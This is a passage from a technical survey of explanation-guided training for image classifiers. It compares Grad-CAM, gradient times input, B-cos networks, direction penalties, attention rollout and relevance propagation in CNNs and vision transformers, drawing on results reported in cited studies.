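Many image networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, end in the same simple way. They average each feature map of the last convolutional layer over its cells and pass the averages to one linear layer. The class score is then

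$$f = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} U^k_{ij} + b,$$

where w_k is the linear layer's weight for feature map k. The derivative with respect to a single cell is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial U^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}.$$

This is the same in every cell, so averaging it over the cells changes nothing and α_k is also w_k/Z. Grad-CAM therefore gives

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z}\,U^k_{ij}\Big).$$

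Now treat the feature maps as if they were the input, and compute gradient times input for each cell, summed over the feature maps:

$$\sum_k U^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial U^k_{ij}} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z}\,U^k_{ij}.$$

The only difference is the ReLU. Without it, the map's cells add up to f − b, the score minus the bias. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map, because the gradient of a linear function is constant along any path.

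Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, also prove the equivalence, starting from their own method. HiResCAM multiplies each feature map by its gradient cell by cell, without the averaging in step 3. It matches Grad-CAM in networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, and when applied to the input pixels it is gradient times input. Consistent with this proof, Rao and colleagues found that guiding a standard ResNet-50 through Grad-CAM gave almost the same energy shares and classification scores as guiding it through gradient times input at the last layer. They attributed the remaining differences to randomness in training. So for these networks, choosing between input gradients and Grad-CAM is largely a choice of layer.

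One advantage of using the later layer for training is that the linear layer after it has no flat regions where the gradient would vanish. In the saturation example, f = x_1 + w·min(x_2, 1), the input gradient for the shortcut x_2 was zero at (1, 2) whatever the value of w. Suppose the last layer before the linear one has activations x_1 and min(x_2, 1), which the linear layer adds with weights 1 and w. Both activations are 1 at that point, so gradient times input, applied to the activations, gives the shortcut a score of w, which the penalty can reduce.

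Training on the last-layer map also takes little compute. The map contains only the linear layer's weights and the activations from the forward pass, so the penalty involves no second derivatives. Draelos and Carin point out that a program can get the map's gradients without an extra backward pass. Because the activations appear in the map, the penalty can also change the biases of earlier layers, which get no gradient from an input-gradient penalty on the raw score.

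### Networks with a nonlinear head

The equivalence fails when the layers after the last convolution, often called the head, treat cells differently. VGG networks, for instance, feed the last feature maps into several fully connected layers. If a feature map has the values U = (1, 1) and the head computes f = 2U_1, the gradient is (2, 0) and its average is 1, so Grad-CAM gives (1, 1), although the second cell has no effect on the score. Multiplying the gradient and the feature map cell by cell gives (2, 0), which is correct. With f = U_1 − U_2, the gradients cancel and Grad-CAM is zero everywhere, although both cells matter. A guidance loss on such a map could penalise a model for background it does not use, or let it use background without penalty.

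Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, produced this error in a realistic network. They trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet after fixing to zero all the weights connecting the head to the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 90.4% without the restriction. They made 100 composite images with one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the strip that could not affect the output. The strip's share of the map, measured as a ratio of norms (square roots of summed squares), averaged 22.7% for Grad-CAM and was zero for HiResCAM.

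The less faithful map can look better. Draelos and Carin trained a ResNet-34 variant that ends in one fully connected layer without average pooling. They prove that HiResCAM shows exactly what each location adds to the score in this design. Grad-CAM still had a higher average IoU with the objects' outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Crowd workers compared the two kinds of map on 250 image-class pairs and judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation method is correct.

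Averaging causes more trouble at earlier layers, where the rest of the network is far from linear. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tiled four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on its own tile. They repeated this at many depths in seven networks, and Grad-CAM located the right tile well only near the last layer. Gradient times input and integrated gradients improved steadily with depth, and at the last layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM. Gradient times input, which omits the averaging, is therefore the better choice for guiding a network at an intermediate layer.

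### What the last layer leaves out

A last-layer map is coarse. In a ResNet-50, each of the 7 × 7 cells covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image, so a cell at the edge of a small bird includes both feathers and water, and the penalty can't treat them separately. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that resolution was also why their maps missed thin objects such as bicycles, even though those maps had a finer 14 × 14 grid.

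The ReLU in Grad-CAM also discards evidence against a class. In the gull example, let the landbird score be the average of the feather map minus the average of the ripple map. The gull then contributes 1.5 and the lake −2. After the ReLU, the map is (1.5, 0), with a perfect energy share of 1. But the gull adds 1.5 to both class scores, so the difference between them comes entirely from the lake, and a penalty on this map does not penalize the lake's contribution. Gradient times input keeps the −2, but this helps only if the guidance loss uses it. Of the four losses that Rao and colleagues compare, only the outside-only loss uses negative values, while the other three drop them.

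Location is a subtler problem, because every cell in a late layer responds to a much larger area than the one it covers on the map. We can calculate how much larger from the numbers Taimeskhanov and colleagues give. In their network, only the top five rows of cells were connected to the head. Each row covers 16 pixels, so the five rows cover the top 80 rows of the image, but pixels as far down as row 170 could still affect the output. A cell in the fifth row therefore responded to pixels up to 90 rows below its own patch. HiResCAM correctly identified the cells the head used, but not the pixels those cells depended on. It left the lower 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% had no influence.

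This lets a model satisfy the penalty in explanation-guided training while still using the shortcut. Suppose the convolutional layers carry the ripple signal into the gull's cell, so that the ripple map becomes (4, 0). The waterbird score is still 3.5 and still depends on the lake, but the last-layer map is now (3.5, 0) and its energy share has risen from 0.43 to 1. A map at the input would still show the lake. The last-layer penalty constrains which cells contribute to the score, but not which parts of the image influence those cells.

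### Three networks at five depths

The broadest empirical comparison of these losses is the 2023 study by Rao and colleagues. They used bounding boxes as masks on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, in which an image can contain several labelled objects. These photographs contain natural shortcuts. For example, an unguided network may count a person as evidence for a bicycle because people and bicycles often appear together.

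They guided three kinds of ResNet-50, each with its own attribution method:

- a standard network, with gradient times input
- an X-DNN, with integrated gradients
- a B-cos network, with the explanation built into its architecture.

Hesse and colleagues' X-DNN is a bias-free network. Scaling its input scales every attribution by the same factor, so changing the contrast this way does not change the energy share.

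For each network, they tried the energy, L1, cross-entropy and outside-only losses at the input and after each of the ResNet's four main stages. For a 224-pixel image, the maps after these stages have 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells per side. All networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the new labels without guidance. The guided phase that followed lasted 50 epochs (passes through the training set) on VOC and 10 on COCO. They tried three values of λ for each loss.

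Guidance can improve a network's localisation but lower its accuracy, so choosing a single best checkpoint would require deciding how much accuracy to give up for better localisation. Rao and colleagues instead kept a Pareto front of checkpoints. They scored every checkpoint on validation images for energy share, IoU and F1 (a classification score that combines precision and recall), and discarded one only if another from the same configuration was at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The test results are therefore curves, and one configuration is clearly better than another only if its whole curve lies above the other's.

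### How B-cos networks work

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies its input x by a weight vector w and adds up the results. The sum equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a neuron can produce a large output simply because its weights are large. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace this operation with

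$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and B is a number greater than 1. For the input (3, 4) and the weight vector (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so with B = 2 the output is 1.8. An input of the same length that points exactly along the weights, (5, 0), gives 5. No input of length 5 can give more. To produce a high class score, training therefore has to turn the weights towards patterns that actually occur in images of the class.

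The cosine factor is just a number once the input is known, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Multiplying the matrices of all layers together gives

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x,$$

where W(x) has one row per class. The contribution of pixel i to class c is then

$$A_i = [W(x)]_{c,i}\,x_i.$$

The network has no bias terms, so these contributions add up exactly to the class score. The map plays the same role as gradient times input, although W(x) differs from the gradient because the cosine factors also change with x. The weights align with patterns typical of the class, so the maps tend to trace the object in fine detail. Böhle and colleagues built B-cos versions of common architectures with ImageNet accuracy similar to that of the originals, and their best models exceeded 80% top-1.

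### What depth changed

The B-cos network responded best to guidance at the input. The table compares the energy share of a guided B-cos network on VOC with the highest shares the other two networks reached.

| Network | Attribution method | Energy share (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | built-in explanation | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| X-DNN | integrated gradients | 62.3 | 68.9 |
| Standard | gradient times input | 55.8 | 69.0 |

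The B-cos network also lost much less F1 for its gain than the others did. Guidance at the input barely changed the IoU of the standard network and the X-DNN but clearly raised that of the B-cos network. These comparisons change the architecture and the attribution method together, so they don't isolate the effect of either. The B-cos maps scored higher even before guidance.

At the last layer, guidance improved the energy share and the IoU of all three networks. Guidance worked better at deeper layers for the standard network and the X-DNN, and about equally well at every depth for the B-cos network. However, the last-layer energy share is measured on a 7 × 7 map, and a high score is arguably easier to reach there than at the input, where the map has to account for the whole network.

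Classification mostly got worse as localisation improved. Rao and colleagues find this unsurprising on VOC and COCO, because the test photographs contain the same helpful context as the training ones. Some guided X-DNNs improved on both, however, in one case by 7.2 points of energy share and 1.4 points of F1 with guidance at the input. The standard network improved on both only with guidance at the last layer. It also gained more from last-layer guidance on Waterbirds-100, where context is misleading.

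To test whether a penalty at a later layer also changes the input-level map, they guided B-cos networks at each later depth and measured the energy share at the input. Guidance after the second stage gave similar localisation to guidance at the input, and training ran 1.7 times faster because computing the map no longer required a backward pass through the whole network. In these networks, the penalty did not just move background signal into the cells inside the box, because the input-level map would have shown that. They tested only B-cos networks, so the result does not show whether late guidance would have the same effect on which pixels a standard ResNet depends on.

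### Noisy input maps

Rao and colleagues suggest that the standard network and the X-DNN do badly at the input because their maps there are noisy, which might make them hard to optimise. They did not test this directly, but earlier work gives reasons to believe it.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) compares a network's gradients at neighbouring inputs. These gradients are similar in a shallow network but become less so as layers are added, and in a plain 50-layer network they are indistinguishable from white noise. The gradients of ResNets of the same depth keep some correlation but are still much less structured than those of shallow networks.

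Gradient descent on a guidance loss works poorly with such a noisy map. Reducing the attribution of a background pixel in one photograph does little for a slightly different photograph, where the same pixel's gradient may have the opposite sign. The penalty then adjusts many unrelated values without consistently training the model to rely less on the lake. Noise also moves the energy share towards the fraction of the image that the mask covers, because pixels outside the mask are about as likely to have positive values as pixels inside it.

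Averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of the noise. In their grid test, Rao, Böhle and Schiele blurred the integrated-gradients maps of the 19-layer network VGG19. With a wide enough blur, these input-level maps located the right tile better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The two methods also agreed more about which images were easy, with the rank correlation between their scores rising from 0.3 to 0.78. So the pixel-level maps contained the coarse information that Grad-CAM shows, but noise obscured it.

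For gradient times input, blurring worked in VGG19 but not in ResNets. Rao, Böhle and Schiele suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because it centres a layer's activations around zero. After centring, the sign of an activation no longer shows whether the feature was present, and some of the information about whether it counted for or against the class moves into the bias terms, which gradient times input leaves out. When they tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer helped. This may help explain how the three networks ranked at the input, since X-DNNs and B-cos networks have no biases for the map to miss. But the X-DNN's maps remained noisy after guidance, so removing biases is evidently not enough, and the alignment of weights in B-cos networks probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

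### Penalising a direction in a hidden layer

A mask cannot isolate a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as a colour cast. But such a shortcut may correspond to a direction in a hidden layer, meaning that adding the shortcut to different images shifts the activations in roughly the same way. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) penalise the model's sensitivity to that shift.

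Split the network into a part that computes the hidden activations, a(x), and a part g that turns them into the class score, so that f(x) = g(a(x)). Let h be the direction of the shortcut. The guidance loss is

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \big(h \cdot \nabla_a\, g(a(x))\big)^2.$$

The expression in brackets is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along h. If a were the pixels and h picked out a single pixel, this would be the input-gradient penalty for that pixel. The direction h therefore replaces the mask. Every layer up to and including the one that produces a(x) has to stay frozen during this training, or h would soon stop pointing along the shortcut.

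Finding h requires images labelled t = 1 if they contain the shortcut and t = 0 if they don't, but no boxes or outlines. A common approach is to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups and use its weight vector as h, but this vector can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the shortcut adds t to the first of two activations, and both contain the same random noise n, so that a = (t + n, n). The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise, so its weight vector is (1, −1). However, adding the shortcut to an image moves the activations along (1, 0). A model that computes g = a_1 + a_2 has the gradient (1, 1), so a penalty on the gradient along (1, −1) is zero even though the shortcut raises the score by 1.

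Dreyer and colleagues use the covariance between activations and labels instead:

$$h = \sum_n \big(a(x_n) - \bar a\big)\,(t_n - \bar t),$$

where the bars denote averages over the labelled images. In the example this gives a multiple of (1, 0), as long as the noise is unrelated to the label. They checked the method on real networks by adding known shortcuts to images and recording how the activations moved. In VGG-16, the cosine similarity between h and the average movement was above 0.9. For directions from linear classifiers and other regression methods, it was below 0.6.

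Their experiments cover four shortcuts, two of which have no specific location in the image. They brightened the images of one age group in a set of hand X-rays used to estimate children's age. In the ISIC skin-lesion photographs, they hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where people can hardly see it. They also stamped a time on ImageNet photographs of one kind of fish. The fourth shortcut already exists in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which people with visible collars are rarely blond. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on test images that contain the shortcut.

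| Network | Training | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Unguided baseline | 49.8 | 34.9 | 43.5 | 82.8 |
| VGG-16 | Input-gradient penalty | 49.8 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 91.2 |
| VGG-16 | Direction penalty | 77.7 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 92.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Unguided baseline | 46.3 | 56.8 | 52.9 | 58.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Input-gradient penalty | 47.9 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 74.7 |
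| ResNet-18 | Direction penalty | 74.2 | 71.2 | 64.0 | 75.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Unguided baseline | 44.3 | 62.9 | 53.2 | 58.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Input-gradient penalty | 49.6 | 68.7 | 59.1 | 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Direction penalty | 70.3 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 77.6 |

The direction penalty helps most on brightness, where the input-gradient penalty has almost no effect. The setup favors the direction penalty, however, because the area to ignore for brightness and the hidden message was the entire image, so the input-gradient penalty also suppressed useful features. The collar is a fairer test because it has a location and occurs naturally, and there the direction penalty leads by only 0.6 to 2 points.

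Some of the gains came with lower accuracy on clean images. It fell from 75.1% to 71.1% for ResNet-18 on X-rays, and from 84.2% to 78.7% for EfficientNet-B0 on skin photographs. Dreyer and colleagues expect such losses when the shortcut's direction overlaps with directions that carry useful information. A simpler method suppresses the direction in the activations at test time, without a penalty. It did nearly as well on brightness in VGG-16, at 77.4%, but it was unreliable, and accuracy fell to 29.6% for EfficientNet-B0 on the skin photographs.

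Because the penalty acts on the gradient of a chosen score, it can also remove a shortcut for one class and leave it for others. This is useful for a timestamp, which is irrelevant to recognising a fish but contains digits like those that help identify a digital clock. When Dreyer and colleagues penalised only the fish class in VGG-16, accuracy on classes such as "digital clock" held up, but it fell when they suppressed the timestamp direction for every class. The penalty lengthened VGG-16's training by about 20%, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty, because the extra backward pass stops at the chosen layer. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer throughout and regard the best choice of layer as an open question.

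## Penalties on attention and relevance maps in transformers

Vision transformers (ViTs) process an image as a list of tokens instead of a grid of feature maps. A typical ViT cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It also adds a class token, which does not represent any part of the image and is usually the only token passed to the final classifier. Information about the image can reach the class token only through attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, so attention weights are an obvious candidate for an attribution map. A penalty on these weights also needs no second derivatives, because the network already computes the weights in the forward pass.

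### Raw attention and rollout

In each layer, token i receives a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens,

$$o_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where v_j is the value vector that the layer computes from token j, and P_ij is the attention weight. A softmax makes the weights positive and makes each row of P add up to 1. A residual connection then adds o_i to the token's old vector, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Most layers run several attention steps, called heads, side by side.

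Raw attention, the simplest map, is the class token's row of P in the last layer, averaged over the heads. As with last-layer Grad-CAM, the network may already have mixed information about the lake into the gull's position by that layer.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results across the L layers:

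$$\hat P^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar P^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat P^{(L)} \cdots \hat P^{(2)} \hat P^{(1)}.$$

The bar denotes the average over heads. The attribution map is the class token's row of R, excluding the class token's own entry. The same paper proposes attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each patch to the class token. By the paper's complexity formulas, attention flow would take roughly 470,000 times as many operations as rollout in a 12-layer ViT with 197 tokens, which rules it out for training.

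Consider a network with two layers, a class token and two patches, A and B. In each layer the class token gives 0.5 of its attention to itself, 0.4 to A and 0.1 to B, and each patch attends only to itself. Averaging with the identity changes the class token's row to (0.75, 0.2, 0.05) and leaves the patches' rows alone. The product of the two layers then gives

- class token: 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625
- patch A: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.35
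- patch B: 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.0875.

For each patch, the first term is what the class token picked up in layer 1 and kept, and the second is what it picked up in layer 2.

Rollout doesn't use a class score, so it produces the same map for "waterbird" and "landbird". This is a problem for photographs with several labels. If a picture shows a person on a bicycle, the mask for "bicycle" excludes most of the person and the mask for "person" excludes most of the bicycle, but both labels share one rollout map. Outside-only penalties for the two labels would push that map towards the small area where the masks overlap.

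Value vectors don't appear in the calculation either. Let A show the lake and B the gull, and suppose the lake's value vector is zero in both layers, so its content never affects the output. Rollout still gives the lake 0.35. A penalty can remove this score by moving the 0.4 from the lake to the class token itself. If the class token's value vector is also zero, every o_i that reaches the classifier stays the same, and so does the prediction.

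The opposite error, in which the network satisfies the penalty but relies on the lake as much as before, is worse. Suppose the lake's value vector is not zero and the classifier relies on it. Training can cut the attention on the lake from 0.4 to 0.04, give the difference to the class token, and make the lake's value vector ten times longer. The class token receives exactly what it received before, since 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 × 1, but rollout for the lake falls from 0.35 to 0.039, and the gull's energy share rises from 0.20 to 0.71. The penalty does not discourage this solution, because rollout contains no weights from the classifier or from the last layer's value vectors, so those weights receive no gradient from the penalty.

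Some papers defend rollout as a way to inspect a network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it because attention matrices are part of the network's own forward pass, but acknowledges that it doesn't separate classes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets it as propagation through attention only, not as the exact evolution of the hidden states. Rollout did poorly at finding the relevant region in *AtMan* (2023), which compares attribution methods on generative models. On the photograph collection OpenImages, rollout had a mean average precision of 43.6, against 65.5 for the paper's own method, which changes attention weights and records the effect on the output. However, the test required adapting rollout to a kind of model it wasn't designed for, and the adapted maps had large artifacts at the last image patches.

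### Weighting attention by gradients

Gradient-weighted attention, which Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf developed in 2021, brings the class score back in. A simple version multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the class score f with respect to that weight, drops negative products, averages over the H heads and adds the identity:

$$\tilde P^{(\ell)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial P^{(\ell,h)}} \odot P^{(\ell,h)}\right).$$

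Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives the map, as in rollout.

The last layer shows why multiplying attention by its gradient helps. If we ignore the MLP, we can write the class score as f = u · o, where o is what the class token receives and u is the weight vector for one class. The derivative of f with respect to the attention on the lake is u · v, where v is the lake's value vector. The attention times this derivative is exactly what the lake adds to the score, so it is zero when v is zero. Training can't satisfy a penalty on this product by shrinking the attention tenfold and lengthening v tenfold, because the product stays the same. Each class has its own u and therefore its own map.

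This requires a second backward pass, because the map now contains a gradient. The ReLU also discards evidence against a class, as it does in Grad-CAM. The average treats all heads alike, although some may have little to do with the prediction. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) tries to fix this by identifying the important heads and propagating relevance mainly through them.

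### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the network. Its guiding principle is conservation. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the scores in every layer should add up to the class score. For a linear layer with inputs x_i and weights w_ij, the usual rule is

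$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon}\,R_j,$$

where R_j is the relevance of output j and the small number ε prevents division by zero. If two inputs of 1 have the weights 3 and −1, the output is 2 and the inputs get the scores 3 and −1.

LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, whatever the slope. This can solve the saturation problem. In f = x_1 + w·min(x_2, 1), the gradient for x_2 at (1, 2) is zero. If the network applies min(·, 1) as an activation function, its output of 1 contributes w to f, and LRP assigns all of w to x_2. A squared penalty on x_2's relevance then shrinks w. But a ReLU network can compute min(x_2, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x_2), in which case the whole contribution comes from the constant 1 and x_2 gets no relevance. Two networks that compute the same function can get different relevance maps.

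Attention needs a rule of its own because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, an attention weight and a value. For a product f = av, gradient times input gives av to each factor, or 2f in total. A conserving rule has to divide the relevance between them, for instance by giving each factor half. Early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the MLPs, according to *A Close Look*. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, covers both. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it in a form close to gradient times input,

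$$A = x \odot \tilde\nabla_x f,$$

where the tilde marks a gradient that the software computes with altered rules at the nonlinearities, attention and normalisation layers. One backward pass produces the map, and training on it takes a second.

### RobustViT and Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning

*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) presents RobustViT, a method that fine-tunes existing pretrained ViTs on a fairly small number of images with foreground masks. The loss lowers relevance on the background, encourages the network to use as much of the foreground as possible, and keeps its decisions confident. Lowering background relevance alone would still allow a network to recognise a bird from a few pixels of the beak. Chefer and colleagues reported a marked improvement on shifted test data. They also found that a self-supervised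 ViT could supply the masks, so the method doesn't need human annotators.

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, built on RobustViT's code but changed the masks. The language model GPT-4o-mini lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. The segmentation system Grounded-SAM then finds these concepts in each image, and the mask is the union of the regions it finds. Some concepts may describe context, and Elisha and colleagues give water as useful evidence for a duck. On Waterbirds, a mask that included water would permit the shortcut that guidance is supposed to remove, so this approach seems better suited to improving general robustness than to removing a known shortcut.

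They fine-tuned for 50 epochs on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. They computed attribution maps with AttnLRP and guided them with a log loss that raises relevance inside the mask and lowers it outside. The classification loss used the network's own prediction as the target instead of the true label. In their ablation on ViT-B, a standard mid-sized ViT, using the network's predictions gave 24.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 21.4% with true labels and 18.0% without the classification loss.

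ImageNet-A, one of the study's five shifted test sets, contains natural photographs that ordinary ImageNet models misclassify. ObjectNet varies backgrounds, viewpoints and object poses, ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. SI-Score is synthetic and varies the location, rotation and size of objects. The next table gives ViT-B's accuracy on SI-Score, in percent. RRR is Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty, GradMask is another method that uses input gradients and masks, and RRDA uses explanations to choose data augmentations.

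| Training | Location | Rotation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 34.26 | 40.26 | 55.26 |
| GradMask | 35.18 | 42.15 | 57.45 |
| RRR | 36.42 | 44.83 | 59.14 |
| RRDA | 38.54 | 50.73 | 62.72 |
| RobustViT, human masks | 39.02 | 51.69 | 62.49 |
| RobustViT, automatic masks | 38.51 | 50.28 | 61.28 |
| Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning | 39.15 | 52.15 | 63.15 |

Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning beats RobustViT with human masks by less than 0.7 points here, but by as much as 2.3 points on another network, DINOv2. Both clearly beat the input-gradient penalties. Elisha and colleagues had trouble getting the background loss to converge for RRR and GradMask, and found RRR very sensitive to its settings, so those rows may understate how well an input-gradient penalty can work in a ViT. RRDA, which uses data augmentation, is arguably the more interesting comparison because it comes within 1.5 points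 of the best result in every column.

The gains carried over to the 500 classes with no images in the fine-tuning set. This table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across four networks, one of them convolutional.

| Test set | Fine-tuned classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| ImageNet-A | +7.31 | +7.98 |
| ObjectNet | +6.06 | +6.49 |
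| ImageNet-R | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.38 | +0.83 |

Among the shifted test sets in the table, the improvement is smallest on sketches and art. These often have plain backgrounds, so we would expect this pattern if the networks had learned to rely less on background. However, the study lacks an important control, because its baseline is the original network rather than one fine-tuned in the same way with λ = 0. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the guidance loss and how much from 50 more epochs of training.

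The size of the change in the maps is also a poor predictor of the change in accuracy. IoU with human outlines rose by 5.3 points for ViT-B and by 12.5 points for DeiT-III, another ViT. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B nevertheless gained about 8 points on both groups of classes, while DeiT-III gained 6.0 points on the fine-tuned classes and 7.7 on the others.

### Comparing maps as training targets

Elisha and colleagues also ran the same fine-tuning on ViT-B with other attribution maps. Gradient-rollout is a rollout of gradient-weighted attention. IIA (iterated integrated attributions) extends integrated gradients to a network's inner layers. Accuracies are in percent.

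| Map in the guidance loss | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 25.88 | 43.32 |
| Gradient-rollout | 26.43 | 46.92 |
| IIA | 26.94 | 47.58 |
| AttnLRP | 27.82 | 48.54 |

AttnLRP ranks first on both test sets and Grad-CAM last. This is the most direct evidence on the choice of map for a transformer, but it covers only one network and two test sets. Elisha and colleagues repeated their main experiment with five random choices of classes, and AttnLRP's standard deviation was 0.14 points on ImageNet-A and 0.39 on ImageNet-R. Its leads over gradient-rollout, 1.4 and 1.6 points, are much larger than that. But they give no standard deviations for the other maps and don't report retuning the loss weights for each map. Weights that suit AttnLRP may not suit a map with a different distribution of values.

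The paper's figures for what seems to be the same model also vary from table to table. ViT-B with AttnLRP scores 27.8% on ImageNet-A in the main results, 26.1% in the comparison of masks and 24.1% in the comparison of loss terms. On ImageNet-R it scores 48.5% in the main results and 36.7% in the comparison of masks, so only comparisons within a table are safe. In the comparison of masks, the original ViT-B scores 16.1% on ImageNet-A. If roughly the same baseline applies to the comparison of maps, training on Grad-CAM already gives most of the improvement, and switching to AttnLRP adds about two points. Replacing ordinary object outlines with concept masks raised accuracy by a similar amount, from 24.1% to 26.1%.

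It is also unclear exactly what they trained on. The propagation rule they print for AttnLRP is

$$\Phi_i^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_j \frac{P_{ij}\,\Phi_j^{(\ell)}}{\sum_k P_{kj} + \varepsilon},$$

where Φ is the relevance and, on the reading that makes the rule work, P_ij is the share of token j's attention that goes to token i. The denominator is then about 1, and the rule only multiplies relevance by attention weights. In the two-layer example it would give patch A 60% of the class score even if A's content never affected the output. Scaling the map to between 0 and 1, as they do, would also remove most of what depends on the class. Taken literally, then, the equation is close to plain rollout without the residual term. Elisha and colleagues describe AttnLRP as combining information from the attention and MLP blocks, so their code probably does more than the equation.

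None of these studies trains a network on plain rollout and compares it with the alternatives. Gradient-rollout comes closest, but its gradients repair rollout's main defects. The case against rollout as a training target therefore depends on the argument from value vectors and class scores. That argument is strong enough that an experiment would mainly show how often training exploits the loophole.

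### CAMAL and H-EGL

Papers on transformers often use "attention" to mean some other map. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as attention supervision, but the map is Grad-CAM. For a ViT, the method drops the class token and arranges the patch tokens in a grid, which serves as a convolutional layer's feature maps. If the classifier reads only the class token, the grid has to come from before the last attention step, because after that step the patch tokens don't affect the output and their gradients are zero.

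The guidance loss is the average attribution outside the mask minus the average inside. To save time, Hundal and colleagues add up the class scores of all images in a batch and run one backward pass from the sum, instead of one pass per image. This gives the right gradient for each image unless a later layer mixes images, as batch normalisation does during training.

The ViT's maps had a much higher IoU when the loss used human-verified outlines than when it used regions from CLIP: 80.2% against 3.2% on photographs of pets, 80.7% against 10.1% on flowers, and 42.8% against 1.8% on breast ultrasound images. Hundal and colleagues report accuracy better than or comparable to the unguided baseline's. However, they used ten-fold cross-validation, so the test images came from the same collections as the training images, and a shortcut in a collection would have helped on both.

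Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, do train on attention weights. Their network, H-EGL, avoids rollout's lack of class information through its architecture. It turns the name of each disease into a query that attends to the image tokens, so every disease has its own attention map. One guidance loss compares this map with the region that radiologists marked. Another needs no masks and pushes the maps for different diseases apart by penalising their cosine similarity:

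$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}\right|,$$

where C is the number of diseases and A_i is the map for disease i.

Shu and colleagues trained on 3,025 chest X-rays with four possible conditions and tested on 553. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, in percent. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

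| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided baseline | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 68.2 ± 2.5 |
| Radiologists' masks only | 88.4 ± 0.2 | 66.9 ± 1.2 |
| Separation loss only | 89.3 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 |
| Both | 89.3 ± 0.7 | 69.4 ± 1.9 |

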